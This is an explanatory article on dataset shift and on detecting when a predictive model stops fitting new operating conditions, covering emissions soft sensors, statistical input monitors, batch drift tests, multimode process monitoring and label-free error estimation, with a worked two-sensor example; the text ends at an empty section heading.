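# Detecting when a trained model no longer fits new operating conditions, and choosing what to transfer with little data

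## What does it mean for a trained model to lose validity when operating conditions change?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data it is later applied to. For example, engineers fit a model to records from one season, machine or load, then use it for another, where the relation it learned may not hold. They have to notice when the predictions have become too inaccurate to use, often without any measurement of the quantity the model predicts. If the model needs replacing, they also have to decide what to carry over from it, because they usually have only a handful of measurements from the new conditions.

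### A gas turbine and its emissions model

Regulators limit the nitrogen oxides (NOx) that gas turbines emit. An operator can measure these emissions with an analyser in the exhaust stack or estimate them from readings the plant already takes, such as temperatures, pressures and shaft speed. Engineers call a model that estimates one quantity from readings of others a soft sensor, and one that estimates exhaust gases a predictive emission monitoring system. In the United States, *Performance Specification 16* (2017) from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the tests that such a system must pass before an operator can use it to show compliance.

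The operator declares an operating envelope, meaning the minimum and maximum of every input. Predictions from outside the envelope do not count as quality-assured data. The operator also compares the model with direct measurements at low, middle and high load, in at least 27 runs if the model is to show continual compliance. The gap, with an allowance for the small number of runs, may not exceed 10 percent when concentrations are above 100 parts per million, or 20 percent when they are between 10 and 100. The operator must also check the input sensors daily, and EPA allows a sub-model to do this by cross-checking the sensors against one another. The model may need certifying again if the turbine ages or starts running in a new mode. For example, an operator who certified a model at 80 to 100 percent of the unit's range has to repeat the tests to use it at 50 to 100 percent.

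The emissions model is the *reference predictor*, the model whose continued validity is in question. The daily sensor check is a simple *monitoring model*, a second model or statistic that tracks inputs, predictions or errors and raises an alarm. An *operating condition* is a regime (a load range, product grade, season, site or machine) under which the data follow one stable joint distribution. The *source condition*, here 80 to 100 percent load, has plentiful training data, while the *target condition*, here the lower loads, has little. "Target" on its own means the quantity to predict, here NOx, and a *label* is a measured value of it.

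Dividing a plant's life into regimes is a common simplification. *Learning, fast and slow* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini, 2025) assumes that the signals driving a process stay in one range for a while and then move to another, as the load on an energy system does between seasons. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) adds product demand and raw-material prices to the reasons conditions change, and puts the lack of labelled data first among the obstacles to building good soft sensors.

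### Validity depends on error

Write f for the reference predictor and choose a loss, such as the squared difference between prediction and truth. The *risk* of f under a condition is its expected loss there: R_S(f) in the source condition, R_T(f) in the target condition. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful when

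R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the user sets in advance. The predictor remains valid as long as the inequality is false. A user can also state the tolerance as a percentage of the source risk or as a fixed ceiling on error, which is closer to what EPA does. If conditions drift instead of jumping, Podkopaev and Ramdas replace R_T(f) by the running risk, the average expected loss since monitoring began, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same criterion. A long good spell can then mask a recent deterioration for some time.

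On this definition, a change in the data is not by itself a loss of validity. The two are easily confused in practice because changes in the data are much easier to observe than changes in error. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) had NOx measurements from one turbine but only operating data from 56 others. Their monitoring model gives each prediction a trust score based on several signals, including distance from the training data and disagreement between copies of the predictor. About 99 percent of predictions on the labelled turbine fell in the top trust level, compared with 45 percent on the rest of the fleet. The other turbines therefore differ from the labelled one, but Potts and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the NOx estimates for those turbines are too inaccurate,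 because nobody measured their emissions.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the target. Their joint distribution factors as

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y given X).

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y given X) stays the same. *Concept shift* is a change in P(Y given X), whether or not P(X) also changes. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey illustrates covariate shift with lung cancer. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk that goes with a given smoking habit, so a correct model of that risk needs no revision.

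For squared error the factoring shows where harm can come from. At any particular input x, the expected loss of f is

r(x) = Var(Y given x) + (f(x) − E[Y given x])²,

which is the noise in the target plus the squared gap between the prediction and the best possible prediction. The risk is the average of r(x) over P(X). Covariate shift leaves r(x) alone and changes how often each x comes up. Concept shift can change r(x) itself.

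Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, and that assumptions about which distribution changed are unverifiable and often unrealistic. In medicine, for example, the prevalence of a disease and the symptoms it produces can both change in one season. This seems right for alarms, but the kind of shift matters after an alarm because the repair depends on which relations still hold.

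### The two-sensor example

A small linear system illustrates these definitions. In the source condition, an upstream sensor x1 follows N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is y = 2·x1 + e, and a downstream sensor measures the target with noise, x2 = y + h. The noise terms e and h are independent, and each follows N(0,1).

The best predictor averages two equally good estimates of y: 2·x1, which is off by e, and x2, which is off by h. The average is x1 + 0.5·x2. Its error is 0.5·(e − h), so its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A predictor that uses only x1, 2·x1, has a mean squared error of 1.0. The table shows how both source predictors perform without changes in three new conditions.

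| Condition | What is different | Do the inputs change? | Does P(Y given X) change? | Error of x1 + 0.5·x2 | Error of 2·x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | – | – | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (a) Harmless shift | x1 has mean 3 | Yes | No | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (b) Sensor offset | x2 = y + 2 + h | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| (c) Hidden change | y = 2·x1 + 2 + e and x2 = y − 2 + h | No | Yes | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the harmless shift, the mean readings of both sensors move far, from 0 to 3 for x1 and from 0 to 6 for x2. The prediction error is still 0.5·(e − h), because the formula is right everywhere.

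The sensor offset adds 2 to x2 and therefore 1 to every prediction, which raises the mean squared error by 1² to 1.5. This shift is harmful if the tolerance is 0.5 but not if it is 1.5. The relation between x1 and y has not changed, so x1 on its own is an *invariant feature set*, meaning a set of features whose relation to the target is the same in both conditions. The predictor that uses x2 was twice as accurate in the source condition as the one that uses only x1, but it is now less accurate. Storkey calls this kind of change in measurement *domain shift* and explains why such a predictor is fragile. A model can predict y well from readings that y causes, such as x2, but an intervention on how those readings arise alters P(Y given X), so good performance before the change does not guarantee good performance after it.

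In the hidden change, the target rises by 2 and the downstream sensor reads 2 lower for the same target value, as might happen if a turbine aged while its instrument drifted. The two changes cancel, so x2 = 2·x1 + e + h still holds, as in the source condition. The model's predictions are now 2 too low on average, but no statistic of the inputs alone can distinguish the two conditions.

A sensor offset changes both P(X) and P(Y given X), and real shifts are often mixed in this way. A change in the inputs alone doesn't show whether P(Y given X) has changed too. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example in which a sensor measures an outcome plus noise, and its average reading rises to 2. Two explanations fit the readings equally well. If the sensor works as before, the average outcome has also risen to 2. If the distribution of outcomes for a given reading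 has stayed the same instead (covariate shift), the average outcome is 1.

The two-sensor system has the same ambiguity. If x2 is working correctly and y has really risen by 2, the inputs have the same distribution as under the sensor offset, and the error of x1 + 0.5·x2 is again 1.5. But the predictions are now 1 too low instead of 1 too high, and using x1 alone would raise the error to 5.0.

### Why covariate shift can still hurt

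A shift in the inputs alone is harmless when the predictor is exactly right at every input, but fitted models seldom are. If y = x² and x follows N(0,1), the best-fitting straight line is flat, y = 1, with a mean squared error of 2. If the mean of x then moves to 3, the error of that line rises to 119, even though the relation between x and y has not changed. A line fitted in the new region, y = 6x − 8, brings the error back to 2. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that with plentiful data the best remedy for a misspecified model is to weight each training point by how much more common its inputs are in the new condition than in the training data. When the model is correctly specified, the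 ordinary unweighted fit is best.

Even a correctly specified model can lose accuracy after a shift when training data are scarce. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the extra error from estimating parameters with n source records. This error scales as Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target conditions, which measure how precisely data from each condition would determine the parameters. The trace is large when predictions in the target condition depend on directions in which the source data hardly varied. For the two-sensor predictor with a fitted constant, the trace is 3 in the source condition and 12 under the harmless shift. With 50 training records, the extra squared error is about 0.03 in the source condition and 0.12 after the shift, on top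 of the unavoidable 0.5. The paper also proves that no method restricted to the same source data can improve on the maximum likelihood fit by more than a constant factor.

The noise term in r(x) can also raise risk. If the target is less predictable at the new inputs, risk rises even for a perfect model, and refitting with the same input variables cannot lower it.

How much a model's error grows under new conditions varies widely. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, trained models on seven engineering datasets and tested them beyond the training conditions. In five of the datasets, an input went past its training range. The typical (root-mean-square) error grew 1.4-fold for a power plant in hotter weather than any in its training data, 5.6-fold for the heating load of buildings with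 more glazing, and 70-fold for the resistance of yacht hulls at higher speeds. Part of the increase came from the form of the models. Tree-based models predict a constant beyond the last value they trained on, so two of them predicted the same heating load at 40 percent glazing as at 25 percent, 22.8 kWh/m², when the true average at 40 percent was 25.4.

The other two datasets had inputs that largely overlapped and a relation that changed. For an air-quality sensor calibrated before December and used through the winter, the error doubled even though at most 1.6 percent of the new readings fell outside the training range on any one input. Covariate shift is therefore not necessarily the milder kind. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of a change in P(Y given X) fail when source and target inputs do not overlap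 at all, because there is no common x at which to compare the two conditions. The label "covariate shift" in the yacht case depends on knowing that the same physics applies at both speeds, which the training data could not have established.

### The decisions an operator faces

When a plant enters a new operating condition, its operator has to notice the change, judge whether it is harmful, identify the kind of shift, choose what to keep, refit the rest and check the result.

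An operator can detect the harmless shift and the sensor offset from the inputs alone, but not the hidden change. Judging whether a shift has harmed the model requires some evidence about its prediction error, since the harmless shift moves the inputs further than the offset does. What is worth keeping then depends on the kind of shift. After a sensor offset, the operator can keep x1 and discard x2, or keep both and subtract 1 from the prediction. After the hidden change, neither sensor has its old relation to y, but only the model's constant is wrong, and the coefficients 1 and 0.5 are still correct. Soft-sensor engineers often refit only this constant, shifting the output toward recent laboratory values, which they call bias updating. The last check needs new measurements. After a change that could significantly alter emissions, EPA gives operators 60 operating days or 180 calendar days,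 whichever ends first, to repeat the certification tests.

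## How can a monitoring model notice that inputs have changed?

The simplest monitoring models use only the inputs, so they need no measurements of the target. They compare new readings with stored readings from the source condition, either one at a time or in batches. They test for any change in the input distribution, harmful or not.

### Distance and reconstruction error

Process engineers have long relied on Hotelling's T², which measures how far a reading lies from the average normal one. Let x be the vector of sensor readings, m its mean in the source condition and S its covariance matrix there. Then

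T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reading is from the mean in standard deviations, accounting for correlation between sensors. If two temperatures normally rise together, a reading with one high and the other low gets a large T² even when each is within its usual range.

With dozens of correlated sensors, S⁻¹ magnifies noise, so engineers often apply principal component analysis (PCA) first. PCA finds the few directions along which normal readings vary most. Put k of these directions in the columns of a matrix P, and let x now stand for the readings after centring and scaling. The scores are t = Pᵀx, and T² becomes the sum of tᵢ²/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the normal variance of score i. The part of the reading that the k directions cannot reproduce gives a second statistic, the squared prediction error:

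SPE = ‖x − P Pᵀ x‖².

The "prediction" here is a reconstruction of the inputs and does not involve the target. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) explains that T² monitors the space spanned by the principal components, while SPE monitors the directions outside it. T² grows when the plant moves unusually far along a familiar pattern, for example when all flows rise with the load. SPE grows when the pattern breaks, as when one flow meter drifts and the others do not. Engineers plot both because each misses changes that the other detects.

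An autoencoder can replace PCA to capture curved relationships between variables as well as straight-line ones. It is a neural network with an encoder E, which compresses x into a few latent variables, and a decoder D, which rebuilds x from them. The monitor tracks the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − D(E(x))‖². *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) presents this as a nonlinear generalisation of PCA monitoring. The monitor misses any change that the autoencoder reconstructs well, and those changes are hard to predict when the network is flexible.

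### Setting the limit

An alarm needs a control limit, a value that normal readings rarely exceed. The limit is often set at the 99.73th percentile because 99.73 percent of values in a normal distribution fall within three standard deviations of the mean. False alarms then occur on 0.27 percent of normal readings, or about four times a day in a plant that logs a reading every minute.

If the readings are normally distributed and there are plenty of them, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors or scores. For two sensors the 99.73 percent limit is 11.8. When m and S come from a small sample, the limit has to be wider. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) gives the correction for r scores and n records:

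limit = r(n² − 1) / (n(n − r)) · F,

where F is the chosen percentile of the F distribution with r and n − r degrees of freedom. With 50 records and two scores, the limit rises from 11.8 to 14.0.

Real plant data often don't follow a normal distribution. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) therefore splits the records from normal operation in two, fits the model on one part and sets the limits at empirical percentiles of the other, the tuning records. Using the training records for both would make the SPE limit too tight, because a model reconstructs the data it was trained on better than new data. The method needs a lot of data, since only about three of every 1,000 tuning records lie above the 99.73rd percentile.

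T² also reacts weakly to small shifts, because it is calculated from each reading alone. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) gives this as the reason statisticians developed charts with memory, which also use earlier readings. One such chart tracks an exponentially weighted moving average, for example by giving the newest reading a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9. If the readings are independent, the standard deviation of that average is only 0.23 times that of a single reading, so a lasting shift of 1.4 standard deviations in the readings eventually moves the average by about 6 of its own standard deviations.

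### The alarms in the two-sensor example

In the source condition x1 has variance 1, x2 has variance 6 and their covariance is 2. Working out the inverse gives

T² = x1² + (x2 − 2·x1)²/2,

which averages 2. A shift in the means adds the same expression evaluated at the shift. The harmless shift moves the means by (3, 6) and adds 3² + 0 = 9. The sensor offset moves them by (0, 2) and adds 0 + 2²/2 = 2. The hidden change adds nothing.

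The table compares T² with three other input monitors. The SPE column uses PCA with one component on the standardised readings, and the last column repeats the squared error of x1 + 0.5·x2.

| Condition | Average T² | Chance that one reading exceeds 11.8 | Average SPE | Shift in x2 − 2·x1 | Shift in the prediction | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2 | 0.27% | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
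| (a) Harmless shift | 11 | 39% | 0.34 | 0 | 2.8 SD | 0.5 |
| (b) Sensor offset | 4 | 3.6% | 0.52 | 1.4 SD | 0.5 SD | 1.5 |
| (c) Hidden change | 2 | 0.27% | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

T² reacts most strongly to the change that does the least damage. An operator would wait on average two or three readings for an alarm after the harmless shift and 28 after the offset. After the hidden change, every alarm is false, and alarms occur at the usual rate of one in 370 readings. SPE ranks the first two changes correctly. It still reacts to the harmless one because the PCA component gives both standardised sensors equal weight, while the shift moves x1 by 3 standard deviations and x2 by only 2.4.

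The difference x2 − 2·x1 is a better monitor. It equals e + h for any x1, so the harmless shift does not affect it. The sensor offset moves it by 2, or 1.4 standard deviations. With three-sigma limits, a single reading has only a 6 percent chance of raising the alarm, but the average of nine readings has an 89 percent chance. An engineer can build this monitor by regressing one input on another, again without any labels.

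Muñoz-Molina, Cazorla-Piñar and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time detection of uncalibrated sensors using Neural Networks*, built a similar system for the clean rooms of a drug factory, where each room has only one sensor of each kind. They trained a network to predict every sensor's reading from the average of them all. A reading is rejected when it falls outside the confidence interval around its prediction. The system reports a lost calibration when the share of rejected readings over a day stays above a threshold, typically 0.8, for about two weeks. In tests with simulated drifts, it could detect temperature deviations of 0.25 degrees, inside the factory's tolerance of 0.5. If all the sensors drifted together, however, the average would drift too and the discrepancy would largely vanish, much as in the hidden change.

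Muñoz-Molina and colleagues also warn that the network has no reference for correct calibration. If a technician recalibrates a sensor, the system may flag it until someone retrains the network. The monitor of x2 − 2·x1 has the same weakness, because a real rise of 2 in y looks just like the sensor offset. Monitors based on disagreement between several predictors are meant to track the error more closely, but they too are functions of the inputs and cannot detect the hidden change.

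### Comparing batches

A batch of readings can reveal a change that no single reading would. Statisticians treat this as a two-sample problem, in which they test whether the old and new readings could have come from the same distribution. There are four common ways to do this.

The simplest method is to test one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values. Testing K features gives K chances of a false alarm, so the usual Bonferroni correction is to raise an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the false alarm rate the user will accept. These tests miss a change in the correlation between features if each feature's own distribution stays the same.

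A kernel test compares all features together. It scores the similarity of two readings a and b as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new).

If the two sets come from the same distribution, readings are as similar across the sets as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. A permutation test estimates how large a value chance alone produces by shuffling the readings between the two sets many times and recomputing MMD² each time. A poorly chosen kernel width σ can hide a change in a single feature among the noise of the others.

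A third way is to train a classifier to tell old readings from new ones. The tester trains it on half of each set and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the sets are the same size, accuracy clearly above 50 percent means the distributions differ. The classifier also identifies the readings most typical of the new condition, but training it uses up half the data.

Finally, the tester can feed both batches to the reference predictor and compare the outputs, which reduces hundreds of inputs to a few numbers. For a classifier, this method has a theoretical guarantee if the classes change only in frequency and each class looks the same as before. The sensor offset violates that kind of assumption, since x2 has a different value for the same y. The offset moves the average prediction by only 0.5 standard deviations, compared with the 1.4 by which it moves x2 − 2·x1, while the harmless shift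 moves the average prediction by 2.8.

### What the comparisons found

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared methods for detecting changed inputs, and later work still builds on their comparison. They took two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and altered the test images in ten ways, including noise, rotation and the removal of part of one class. They varied the share of affected images from 10 to 100 percent and the number of test images from 10 to 10,000.

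Testing the outputs of an image classifier worked best overall. With 200 images, it detected 51 percent of the shifts, compared with 41 percent for KS tests on the raw pixels, 32 percent for the kernel test on the raw pixels, and 28 percent for the old-versus-new classifier. With 10,000 images, the output test detected 79 percent. Slight noise remained hard to detect, with a detection rate of 10 percent even with 10,000 images.

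Two other results from Rabanser and colleagues show that a detectable change in inputs can be harmless. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and evaluated it on the opposite range. Their statistical tests detected the change clearly, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found that MNIST's standard training and test sets differ, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Researchers had treated the two sets as coming from one distribution for years, and the difference does no harm.

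More data makes this problem worse. With a million new readings and a much larger reference set, a shift of 0.005 standard deviations in a feature's mean is five standard errors. That is overwhelming evidence of a change, but a change this small would noticeably affect the performance of few, if any, predictors.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Turkish online retailer's data team, shows how such tests behave at that scale. The team first reproduced three of the *Failing Loudly* tests, with detection rates that differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. They then took a table of 137.5 million rows from the retailer's recommendation system, added an artificial label and changed how the label depended on the inputs partway through. They tested inputs and label together, so the results do not measure input-only monitoring. Three of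 the five tests raised false alarms on at least 98 percent of the slices with no injected change. For the KS test, the team traces this to columns that behave like identifiers, combined with a reference sample taken from the first rows of a table instead of at random.

A fast approximation to the kernel test did much better once its threshold was set on slices from before the change. It then detected 80 percent of the slices affected by strong changes, with a false alarm rate of 3 percent, although some of the slices used to set the threshold were also used to measure the false alarm rate. It could not reliably detect weak changes, which altered fewer than 0.6 percent of the labels.

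Repeated testing adds its own false alarms. A monitor that tests 14 independent features every day at the 5 percent level, with no correction, would raise an alarm on about half of the days when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data and counted the days with false alarms. The worst detector was the population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring. It sorts a feature into ten bins, compares the shares of old and new records in each, and raises an alarm above 0.2. It gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on only 1.6 days with 200. This is because chance alone gives the index an average of about 9/n for n new records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200.

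When Singh shifted a single feature, age, by up to 20 years, the KS test detected the change on up to 90 percent of days, while the kernel test with default settings detected it on almost none. The detailed results list identical counts with and without the Bonferroni correction, so Singh's conclusion that the correction substantially reduces false alarms is doubtful. Sequential tests, such as conformal martingales, instead accumulate evidence with each reading and limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

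Testing inputs in batches still seems worth the delay of collecting them. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one set of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. On the harder of the two, the shift cut a small network's accuracy from 98 to 84 percent. Detection generally improved as the batch grew from 16 to 64 images, and one test did well even with 16. Scores for single images were much weaker. The best, a Mahalanobis distance, had a 77 percent chance of ranking a random shifted image above a random ordinary one, and a threshold that caught 95 percent of shifted images also flagged 85 percent of ordinary ones. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the batch tests, however, so the comparison is incomplete. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive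 Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also found that anomaly detectors improve only when the shift is large and mostly miss small covariate shifts.

These methods cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs the same. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the labels of two easily confused forest types in a region containing 22 percent of the forest-cover records. The kernel distance between old and new inputs was zero because the inputs had not changed. A statistic that also used the labels detected the swap at nine standard deviations.

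### A new mode or a fault?

A change of load or product can set off T² and SPE alarms even when the equipment is healthy. Process engineers call operating conditions modes. They can fit one monitor to data from all known modes or a separate monitor to each.

A single monitor for all products may be too permissive. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) compares one shared autoencoder with product-specific ones on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables and, in this study, three product mixes. The limits were set at the 95th percentile of the reconstruction error. When the plant switched to another product without notice, the shared autoencoder detected two of nine switches, while the product-specific ones detected all nine. The gap was small on ordinary faults,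 and neither option did well. The shared model had a 68 percent chance of ranking a faulty reading above a normal one, compared with 72 percent for the product-specific models.

The shared model raises no alarm when the plant switches products. That is fine if the reference predictor was accurate for all three products, since an alarm at every switch would be a nuisance, but the operator needs the alarm if the predictor covered only one. The product-specific monitors also need to be given the product the plant is supposed to be making.

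A mode that nobody has recorded yet is harder to handle. Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, identify modes by the means and standard deviations of the readings and update a PCA monitor when a new mode appears. A stuck valve can shift the means as much as a new product does, so means alone cannot distinguish a fault from a new mode. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Continual learning-based probabilistic slow feature analysis for monitoring multimode nonstationary processes*, therefore add information about how the readings change over time.

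Their method explains the sensor readings by a few hidden variables, called slow features, that change gradually. At time t,

x(t) = V·y(t) + noise and y(t) = Λ·y(t−1) + noise,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of numbers λ between 0 and 1. Each feature has variance 1, and the closer its λ is to 1, the more slowly it moves. A Kalman filter estimates y(t) from the readings so far, and the monitor computes three statistics:

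- T² = yᵀy, the distance of the slow features from their usual centre.
- SPE = εᵀΦ⁻¹ε, where ε is the gap between the new reading and its one-step-ahead prediction and Φ is the normal covariance of that gap.
- S² = ẏᵀΞ⁻¹ẏ, where ẏ = y(t) − y(t−1) is the latest step and Ξ = 2(I − Λ) is its normal covariance.

If all three are within their limits, the process is normal. If S² exceeds its limit, this is taken to mean that the plant's dynamics have changed, and the rule classifies it as a fault. If T² or SPE is too high but S² is not, the plant has moved to a new operating point with its dynamics unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could be either a new mode or a step fault, and the operator has to decide using the data and "limited prior knowledge", which might include a production schedule. If it is a new mode, the operator collects a small set of normal data and updates the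 model. A penalty keeps the parameters that mattered most for earlier modes close to their old values, so that the monitor still works when those modes return. If the operator mistakes a fault for a new mode, the update would train the monitor to accept the fault, a risk shared by other fault detectors that adapt during use.

S² distinguishes fast changes from slow ones, as a calculation with one slow feature shows. If λ = 0.99, then Ξ = 0.02. Assuming the filter follows the feature closely, a jump of 3 in a single step raises S² by 3²/0.02 = 450. If the feature covers the same distance evenly over 100 steps, each step adds only 0.03²/0.02 = 0.045 to an S² that normally averages 1. T² ends up 9 higher in both cases. A slowly developing fault could therefore pass for a new mode.

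Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated stirred-tank heater and on records from a coal pulveriser at a 1,030-megawatt power station in China, with three modes each. They had only 300 normal records for each new heater mode. After the updates, S² flagged 98 to 99 percent of faulty readings in the heater, with a false alarm rate below 2 percent in four of five tests and 10 percent in the other. With a slow-feature model fitted to the second mode alone, S² detected only 0.2 percent. In the pulveriser, S² flagged 88 to 95 percent of faulty readings, with false alarm rates of 1 to 14 percent. The earlier PCA method did better there, with at least 99 percent detection and at most 2.4 percent false alarms, so the reason to use the extra statistic is that it helps distinguish new modes from faults.

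Zhang and colleagues did not score that decision directly. The nearest evidence comes from their control runs, in which they gave a model fitted to one mode normal data from another. Over six such runs, T² exceeded its limit on 4 to 100 percent of readings, and S² on 0.2 to 22 percent. One heater run matched the rule's pattern for a new mode, with T² over its limit on 100 percent of readings and S² on 2.4 percent. But in two of the six runs, S² exceeded its limit on at least 14 percent of readings, and an operator who followed the rule would have declared faults in a healthy plant.

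## Can a monitor without labels tell a harmful change from a harmless one?

A monitor without labels can tell a harmful change from a harmless one only if its user makes an assumption about what has stayed the same, and the user cannot confirm that assumption from unlabelled data. The available methods differ mainly in the assumptions they require.

### What unlabelled data cannot determine

A label-free monitor calculates its alarm from the new inputs, the reference predictor, the stored source records and perhaps some random numbers. Only the new inputs depend on the new condition. If P(X) stays the same, the alarm has the same distribution before and after the change, even if P(Y given X) changes. A monitor with a 5 percent false alarm rate will therefore still raise an alarm 5 percent of the time after such a change, and more inputs won't help. This is why no input monitor could detect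 the hidden change in the two-sensor example.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a more general result for classifiers. Suppose an analyst knows the source joint distribution and the target input distribution exactly, with no sampling error. The analyst can then identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target condition if and only if their assumptions about the shift allow just one P(Y given X) there. Knowing that distribution would also let the analyst derive the best classifier for the target condition. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the optimal predictor, and no single estimator works for every kind of shift.

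Garg and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting covariate shift with label shift, in which the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. The same point holds for a hypothetical vibration sensor. In the source condition, 20 percent of machines are faulty, and the sensor reads high on 80 percent of faulty machines and 10 percent of healthy ones. A predictor that calls a machine faulty whenever the reading is high is wrong 12 percent of the time. In the new condition, the share of high readings rises from 24 to 66 percent, which either kind of shift could fully explain. Under label shift, 80 percent of the machines must now be faulty, and the predictor is wrong 18 percent of the time. Under covariate shift, a high reading still means a two-in-three chance of a fault, 46 percent of the machines are faulty, and the predictor is wrong 24 percent of the time.

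*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes the unrestricted problem as ill-posed and lists a further assumption, sparse joint shift. Under this assumption, the joint distribution of the target and a few features changes, while the distribution of the other features given those few and the target stays the same. Both the sensor offset and the real rise of 2 in y that produces the same inputs fit this assumption. The feature that changes is x2 in the first case and x1 in the second, so an operator would still have to know which feature changed to tell the two cases apart.

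### Confidence and learned error estimates

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and the largest of these is the classifier's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right on 80 percent of the inputs to which it assigns 80 percent confidence. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so we could estimate accuracy without labels if the classifier stayed calibrated after the shift, but neural networks seldom do.

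Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a classifier's error rate in a new condition without labels from that condition. ATC uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate in the new condition. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of held-out source records, and 10 percent of all held-out records have confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25 percent of new inputs fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 25 percent.

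ATC estimated accuracy much better than average confidence did in the tests. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, average confidence was off by 6.0 percentage points on average even after recalibration on source data, while the better version of ATC was off by 0.8. The errors were larger when the new images showed subtypes of a class that were absent from training, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal within a known group. ATC was then off by 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, and average confidence by 22 to 30. A plant that starts making a new product grade may be closer to this harder case.

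Other estimators bring in outside information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's own outputs are unreliable under shift because its biases grow. Its method blends the model's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and measures how closely the original predictions agree with the blend. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the class frequencies in the training data as a reference. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 0.1 of the true rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes. Such a reference should be most useful when the true mix of classes has changed little.

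A second model can also learn to predict the first one's errors, including in regression. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) fit such an error estimator on labelled source data. They then set one threshold for large true errors and another for large estimated errors, so that few of the records the estimator flags have small true errors. In operation, the monitor tracks the share of flagged inputs and raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on that share exceeds the source rate of large errors plus a tolerance. The bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every reading.

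A monitor's flags can be useful even when its error estimator is quite poor. In tests on four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, Amoukou and colleagues removed most of the training records on one side of a feature's median, or in one category, and later reintroduced them. Their estimators explained less than 30 percent of the variance in the errors. In nearly all cases, no more than about a quarter of the flagged records were false discoveries, although the share sometimes reached 40 percent. The flagged records included between 40 and 90 percent of the large errors.

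Their false alarm guarantee assumes that flagged inputs with small true errors do not become more common, on average over time, than in the source condition. This assumption can't be checked without labels, and even if it holds, the monitor can miss a harmful change. In the two-sensor example, the expected squared error is 0.5 at every input in the source condition, so an ideal error estimator learns a constant. A monitor using that estimator would raise no alarm after either the harmless shift or the harmful sensor offset.

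### Disagreement between models

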